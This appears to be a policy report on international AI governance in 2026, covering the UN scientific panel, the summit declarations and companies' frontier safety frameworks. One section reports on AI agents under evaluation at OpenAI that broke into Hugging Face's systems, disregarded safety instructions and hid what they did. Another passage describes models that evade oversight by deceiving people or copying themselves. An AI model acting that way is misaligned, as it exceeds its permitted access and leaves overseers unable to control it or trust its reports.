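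The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from statutes to codes of ethics and company promises. Few come with any measure of real-world effect. Some are not measured at all, and others are measured only by inputs, such as money spent or people trained. The panel listed the effectiveness of these instruments among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and it plans a brief on the question.

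The members did not propose a licensing scheme for frontier models, a capability limit, a moratorium or a treaty. Their only comment on the choice between binding and soft law was that a balanced approach would use both.

But they did write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and they described a permanent UN forum for developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. Guterres was blunter at the launch, telling governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

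Some critics wanted the panel itself to be that blunt. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report a "citation collage" and argued that nobody can write a politically neutral report about a technology that a few billionaires own. The resolution that created the panel requires non-prescriptive reports, so the panel could hardly have done what the foundation wanted. But it could have been blunter within that mandate. The IPCC is also barred from prescribing policy, yet it has stated plainly that human activity is warming the planet.

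The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will go to the second UN dialogue on AI governance, in New York in May, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### A brief about one developer's incident

In September 2026 the panel went beyond a general survey and assessed a failure at OpenAI. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the resulting brief. The members wrote that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but they were more worried about training. They concluded that today's training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, disregard safety instructions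 they are aware of and hide what they did, though they did not predict a severe loss of control.

Two days later, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. A brief can reach diplomats much faster than an IPCC report could, but it is somewhat less rigorous. The panel released this one as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

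In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the wrong party. They say the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, engineers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They want regulators and courts to use ordinary corporate liability rather than wait for a technical fix. Dignum's position is consistent with her stance in 2019, when she was one of the two academics who threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its section on long-term risks.

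The panel partly answers this in a note to its brief, explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and his co-authors reply that the panel forgets its own note elsewhere, for example in writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. The panel accepts that liability can place costs on those responsible, but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.

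The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a model whose training has also gone wrong, and a regulator would want to know about both. But the emphasis matters because it may influence whether readers treat the incident as a scientific puzzle and fund more research, or treat it as negligence and open a case.

### The missing people in the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report, starting with its definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The AI Act's drafters also left it out, though they described a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentioned neither design nor objectives.

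Salvaggio thinks governments without their own AI expertise will copy this blind spot into policy. His example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. He points out that companies trained the models in a way that strengthened the habit, and that executives chose to release them.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, but a definition of an AI system doesn't have to identify who is responsible for it, as long as something else does. The AI Act defines "provider" separately and places the duties there. The panel has no duties to assign, so its choice of words matters more, and the complaint is stronger against it than it would be against a statute. However, the panel did attribute harm mainly to design and deployment decisions in its chapter on information and democracy, as Salvaggio acknowledges. It also described AI persuasion as something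 developers engineer, citing research in which additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive.

### Independence from companies and funders

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. SpaceDaily identifies two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal, so the work has to be done by people with another employer. Companies had a much larger share of the EU's expert group, where they and their lobbying associations held half the seats.

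The panel's funding raises a separate problem. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues at Umeå University object that the panel disclosed no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests, though they say this is not evidence of capture. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are less direct than a salary from a developer but harder for outsiders to spot, which strengthens the case for publishing declarations.

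Kahl defends the panel, pointing out that UN officials assessed declarations of interest before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as having a member step aside from certain matters. He considers this a good example of how to handle members' interests. Even if the UN checked those interests properly, the public cannot see the result. The IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have such a committee and to publish the declarations as well, as the EU's medicines regulator does.

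They also fault the panel for warning that developers assess themselves and then relying on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since the panel could have explained how it adjusted for the source of this evidence. But it could not easily have found better evidence, because the panel can only review existing research and much of what anyone knows about frontier models comes from the companies that own them.

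A further difficulty is that Bengio has chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU Scientific Panel. Kahl also records that the UK awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to employ staff for the Safety Report. Kahl asks whether any institution checks how these appointments interact. He makes no allegation against Bengio, and each appointment makes sense separately.

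The overlap also means that agreement between the two assessments deserves less weight than agreement between two independent ones. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma and its finding that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill.

### Scientific and political legitimacy

A panel earns governments' trust by responding to their concerns, but scientists trust it more if governments leave it alone. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says this divided the states that designed the UN panel. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed letting governments influence it in any way, and largely prevailed.

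The states also failed to agree on rules of procedure. In the IPCC, an assembly of all member governments decides how authors deal with conflicts of interest, drafts and disagreements. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves and then apply them.

Tucker and colleagues asked in July whether governments could filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. According to the panel's September announcement, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". That settles the question of formal control but doesn't explain how members resolve their disagreements. The July report presents a "broad consensus" that no individual member has to endorse in full, and readers can't tell who dissented or on what. The Safety Report set out the opposing opinions on loss of control, which is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know how settled a claim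 is.

### What an assessment can do to a developer

These reports meet none of the four tests. They address governments, place no duty on developers, set no penalty for ignoring them, and give no one the job of checking companies. The UN panel can ask OpenAI for its records of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI can refuse. The panel's brief drew partly on a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The AI Office, by contrast, can compel a developer to hand over documents.

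A shared account of the evidence can still save regulators from proving everything from scratch. The clearest documented case so far is in California. In June 2025, a group of experts convened at the governor's request to advise on frontier AI published a report that cited the International AI Safety Report. Legislators drew on the group's work for a law on frontier developers, which the governor signed in September. The Safety Report was one source among many, and the experts would have known much of the research without it. The UN panel's report is too recent to have had much chance of similar use. The European Commission was questioning OpenAI about safety incidents by late November 2026, after the panel's brief came out. But the Commission had its own reasons and powers to do this, and the timing doesn't show that the brief played any part.

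Climate litigation better shows what effect an established assessment can have. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, a figure that came from the IPCC's work. In 2021 a Dutch district court applied similar reasoning to a company, ordering Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned that order in 2024. It accepted the climate science and agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found that the science did not yield a specific percentage for a single company.

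## Declarations and resolutions adopted by governments

Governments must approve a declaration, so it is better evidence of what they are willing to do than the three international assessments of AI, which experts wrote without needing that approval. But a declaration's wording also depends on how governments reach agreement.

### How governments agree on a text

The host of a summit usually drafts a declaration, sends it to the invited governments for comment, and revises it until enough of them agree to endorse it. Most of this happens before the leaders arrive. For the Paris summit of February 2025, France and India drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit*. A working group on governance also met for seven months. It included 29 states, six international organisations,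 seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

EU governments received a near-final Paris text three days before the summit opened, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They received the New Delhi text even further ahead of the next year's summit. The draft in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, has blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries, but otherwise differs from the final version in little more than spelling and grammar. The summit itself therefore had almost no effect on the declaration.

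UN resolutions take longer. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the 2025 resolution that set up the UN Scientific Panel. They had a first full text, or zero draft, by 19 March, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution five months later. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) adjusted their proposals in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* to the zero draft.

Summits don't vote on their declarations, and the UN General Assembly usually tries to adopt its AI resolutions by consensus too. A government that dislikes a sentence can threaten to stay off the list of endorsers or, at the UN, to call a vote. The drafters can satisfy it by deleting the sentence or choosing a weaker verb. Governments may "commit" or "resolve" to do something, "plan" or "intend" to do it, "encourage" others to do it, "recognise" that it matters, or merely "take note of" it. In 2001 the General Assembly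 confirmed that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. That decision doesn't apply to summits, but the diplomats who draft summit texts know the usage.

Governments hold widely different positions on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from September 2026. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", while Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping". A statement that all four could endorse is unlikely to oblige developers to do anything.

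### Four summit declarations

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 contains the strongest warning of the summit series. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

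The governments promised much less than the warning might suggest. In the UK government's text, they "resolve" to cooperate and to support an international network for frontier safety research, but they only "encourage" developers and others to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The phrase "context-appropriate" lets each company decide how much to publish.

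The summit's most lasting product was the International AI Safety Report. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the UK also launched the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests models, and encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

The second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on safety science and a ministers' statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the declaration and annex, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the longer statement a day later. China endorsed none of the three documents.

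The ministers' statement is the most specific text in the series. It describes two kinds of severe risk: models that meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and others to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also recognised governments' growing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their countries.

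This was the strongest promise governments made at any of the four summits, because it had a subject and a deadline. But even if they had kept it in full, it would have produced only proposals for other governments to consider. The leaders recognised developers' "particular responsibility" and noted a set of pledges that companies had signed at the same summit. In the annex, they said they aimed to link the new safety institutes in an international network, which was formed later that year.

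The February 2025 Paris statement has no thresholds and does not mention the Seoul plan to propose some. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories praise the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments companies made there, and say they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue working on transparency. This is the statement's firmest language on risk, and it places no responsibility on developers.

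Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. It announces a platform and incubator for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work. Separately, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, and the European Commission's president announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

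The first list of signatories to the summit statement had 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported a total of 64 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

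The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most endorsers and the weakest verbs. It began with 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 endorsers, which include the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

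The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its strongest promise is that the participants "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". It mentions industry only where the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policies.

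The declaration mentions several new initiatives, including a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI and a network of scientific institutions. But the governments mostly "take note of" them, a phrase they use six times. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without agreeing to join or fund any of the initiatives, or even expressing support for them.

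| Summit | Main subjects of the text | Severe harms named | Uses of the word "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Dangers of frontier models and research into them | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | 18 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, as three related goals | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight | 22 in the ministers' statement |
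| Paris, 2025 | Access, innovation, jobs, energy and sustainable development | None | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access, economic growth, skills, science and efficient infrastructure | None | 0 |

Governments dropped AI's dangers from the summit texts even though the dangers had not shrunk. Bengio was warning about AI agents at the New Delhi summit. Changes among the participants better explain the shift. The UK chose frontier safety as the subject of the Bletchley summit and invited only 27 other countries. Later hosts had other priorities and invited many governments whose main concern was having too little AI. The United States also changed its policy when Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit.

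The New Delhi declaration appears to have won American support by leaving out parts of the Paris text. The Paris signatories called for avoiding market concentration, protecting human rights and starting a UN dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi declaration includes none of this and doesn't even use the word "governance", so its larger number of endorsers is weak evidence of progress towards common rules. Still, the Bletchley Declaration shows that the United States and China can endorse the same warning about severe risks, at least in a small meeting and under a different American administration.

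### UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on non-military AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed in March with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In the resolution's strongest passage, the Assembly called on states and, "where applicable", others to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. But it didn't identify any such systems or assign anyone to do so.

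China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted in July with American support. It covers capacity-building, which means helping developing countries get the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It encourages richer countries to cooperate and share knowledge, and is even further than the first resolution from regulating developers.

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. The Compact covers digital technology as a whole, from internet access to data. In its section on AI, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Elsewhere, they called on technology companies and developers to keep working on harms from AI-generated content, through measures such as watermarks, labels and safeguards in model training, and to tell the public what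 they were doing.

The Compact comes closer than the other UN texts to setting requirements for developers. Watermarking is a fairly concrete measure, and an outsider can often test for it. But "call on" signals a request, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

The Compact was more successful at creating institutions. The Assembly created both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, less than a year after leaders agreed to them. Governments have also scheduled a high-level review of the Compact for September 2027, whereas none of the summit declarations provides for a review.

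### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting that does not negotiate rules. Its mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and to hold open discussions that help AI serve development. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

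Attendance counts for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance vary. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Soon after the event, the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). By any of these counts, more countries took part than have endorsed any summit declaration.

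The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. This fits how the summit texts changed as more governments joined. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

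The meeting did not adopt a declaration. Its outcome is an 18-page summary that the co-chairs released on 8 September and that governments did not have to endorse. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
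- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few people would dispute these statements, and none concerns what a developer must do before releasing a model. There may also be less agreement on human rights than the summary suggests. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the statements governments made in Geneva found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the one by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Türkiye's and Japan's statements did not mention human rights either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded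 in human rights law.

The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", meaning that governments have not agreed on what international rules should cover, which problems come first or who should be in charge. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, quotes the statement.

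The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities. The results will inform the review of the Compact that September. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far mandated no sessions beyond this one, so the Dialogue's future after May is uncertain.

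The next summit in the other series follows seven weeks later, on 21 and 22 June 2027, at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Japan told the General Assembly in September 2026 that it wants to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity", but gave no date.

### Participation against content

Supporters value these processes mainly for the number of countries they include, since most countries had no part in the earlier initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts described the Geneva Dialogue as a glass half full, and more than one thought it was the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also calls it a rare opening at a time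 when other opportunities for cooperation are shrinking.

Governments are talking about AI more, though speeches don't commit them to anything. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At a Security Council meeting the same week, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance". The United States, which has the most frontier developers, is therefore willing to take part in these talks mainly on condition that they don't lead to international rules.

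A stronger argument for the declarations is that they led to new institutions. Without Bletchley there would probably be no International AI Safety Report, at least in its present form, and that report helped the experts whose work fed into California's law. The Compact led directly to the UN Scientific Panel. Both the report and the panel have survived changes of government and summit theme, but the Seoul ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds has not.

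The loss of that plan also illustrates the main criticism, that nobody follows up. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who had led the work on safety at Geneva, wrote in September 2026 that the dialogue was an important first step. But they argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which ministers from 27 countries had planned to start identifying more than two years earlier. They also wanted a formal channel between the Scientific Panel and the diplomats, and a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the OECD principles and the Seoul pledges.

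In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij writes that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. One proposal from Geneva, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", would link existing initiatives and let smaller groups of countries move ahead on their own. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that even this could not bind the United States or China, but could help other countries agree on shared terms, risk categories and incident reports.

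Such technical work could eventually affect developers. If many countries defined a serious incident in the same way, a national law requiring incident reports would be easier to write and cheaper to comply with, though legislators would still have to pass it. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! expect the Dialogue to achieve most on access to AI technology, because that is where governments' statements overlapped and it fits the UN's development work. They found very little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI development from endangering peace or security.

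Smaller groups can also agree on stronger wording. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, which 22 leaders supported at the outset, according to the Norwegian government. Jahangir and Hendrix report that it calls for tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. This is much closer to a rule for developers than anything in the New Delhi declaration, which had about four times as many supporters. It is still an appeal, and its effect will depend on whether those leaders write its contents into their countries' laws.

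### How the texts do on the four tests

Several of the texts mention developers, but none places a duty on them. In the Compact, governments called on developers to act. The wording about developers in the summit texts weakened over time. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul affirmed or recognised that companies have a responsibility for safety, but at New Delhi they recognised only that voluntary measures by industry were important.

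Neither the Seoul ministers' statement nor the Global Digital Compact sets a precise duty for developers. The ministers described dangerous capabilities well enough for an expert to look for them in a model, but not what a developer should do on finding one, and no later declaration included the thresholds that might have settled this. The Compact is clearer about the action because it mentions watermarks and labels, but it offers them as examples and leaves the choice to companies.

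Nobody has the authority to inspect a developer under any of these texts, and governments hardly check on one another either. Each summit has a new host, who can choose a new subject, and no declaration requires anyone to report on what happened to earlier promises. The Compact is an exception because governments will review it in 2027, but it covers all digital technology and gives them no power to demand a company's records.

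These declarations and resolutions set no penalty for a developer that ignores them, or for a government that endorses one and does nothing. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit and still took part in the New Delhi summit a year later, where both endorsed the declaration.

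## Safety pledges companies made at summits

No developer signed the Bletchley Declaration or the texts that governments endorsed after it, but developers made their own public pledges at the Seoul and New Delhi summits and at a meeting in Paris in November 2026. A company pledge always passes the addressee test, because the developer itself commits to act. It can also be more precise than a declaration, since a dozen or so companies can agree on wording more easily than 91 governments.

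### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. In the text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in the AGORA policy database), 16 organisations promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them.

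| Paragraph | What each company promised | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to consider tests by outsiders |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, explain them, and monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Describe the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds | Which mitigations to use |
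| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if mitigations can't bring the risk back below it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Who has the final say |
| VII | Report publicly on how it is carrying out the promises, and share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as its home government | When to report, and what is too sensitive to publish |
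| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its framework, "if at all" | Whether outsiders take part |

Paragraphs II to IV form an if-then rule. A company first describes a dangerous capability precisely enough that someone can test for it. Meta's framework, for example, describes a model automating an entire cyberattack on a corporate network that follows best security practice. The company then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, the company must reduce the risk, perhaps by filtering the model's answers or tightening security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If nothing reduces the risk enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

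This is the strongest promise in any of the summit pledges. But the company sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company is assigned to check its judgment.

Companies may also change their approach if they tell the public and give their reasons, so a company can weaken much of its framework without breaking its pledge. Some such clause was probably unavoidable in 2024, when the science of measuring these risks had barely begun.

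### Who published a framework

Four companies joined the original 16 signatories, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists signatories added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Twelve of the 20 had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI.

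| | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Stelling and colleagues say that six companies failed to keep the promise, and do not include IBM or Samsung among them. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that builds none could argue that it has nothing to publish. Still, every signatory had promised a framework by a fixed date, and the original 16 had almost nine months to write one.

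At most eleven of the twelve met the deadline with a finished document. xAI had only a draft, and it released Grok 4 before publishing its final framework in August 2025, six months late. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and that the final framework no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also committed to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results and limits.

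By mid-2026, companies had done little more to fulfil their pledges. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework 17 months after the deadline. The institute also told Mistral to publish a full framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

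METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers plan, in their published frameworks, to test whether a model is approaching capabilities that could lead to catastrophic harm. If it is, they plan to protect its weights against more skilled thieves and add safeguards against misuse. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment when those measures are not enough. On paper, the companies that published a framework did broadly what paragraphs II to IV describe.

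Stelling and colleagues examined how firm those plans are, and their results are much less flattering. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave a written explanation for each of the 780 scores. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

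Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies were weakest in these areas:

- Almost none described a way to discover risks outside a few familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- None scored as much as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to risk. A company could express this as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, but most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable".
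- For loss of control over a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

Most companies also kept discretion over when to pause, and it was often unclear who would decide. This considerably weakens METR's finding. A framework may contain conditions for halting, but if it says only that the company "may" halt, an outsider can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

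Companies can fairly object that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices. Stelling and colleagues accept this and describe their criteria as aspirational. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best provision any of its peers had adopted on each criterion.

A more serious limit is that the study grades documents, so a company could score high with an impressive framework it ignores, or low with a terse one despite having careful engineers. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

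### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered the institute's survey. The index's grades for frameworks follow roughly the same order as SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
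|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F | F |

The agreement means less than it seems to, because the index took its indicators for frameworks and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The experts set the grades themselves, without fixed weights. Z.ai got a D- for a framework it hasn't published, mainly because the reviewers considered Chinese regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute against building superintelligence. A single indicator can't have moved the grades much, but a company could reasonably say this one tests agreement with the institute.

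The most important finding in the institute's index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

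These changes are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which has no exception for a company whose rivals do not stop. A company could cite the clause that lets approaches evolve, but that clause seems to cover how companies meet the commitments, and dropping the promise to stop goes further. Still, a company would break paragraph IV only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds, and nobody has the authority to decide whether a company has done so.

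Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification or a log of the changes. This finding is much harder to dispute, because the companies had promised to give their reasons publicly and anyone can compare the old and new versions.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns when Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the card some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaching the commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security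 Institute and other outside testers.

The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable, because people were already using the model before anyone outside Google could read about its risks. But the companies had set no date for the "public transparency" they promised in paragraph VII, or for reporting their models' capabilities and limitations, so Google could be late without being in breach. There would have been little to argue about if the companies had promised to publish a model card on the day of release.

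### A comparison with the White House commitments

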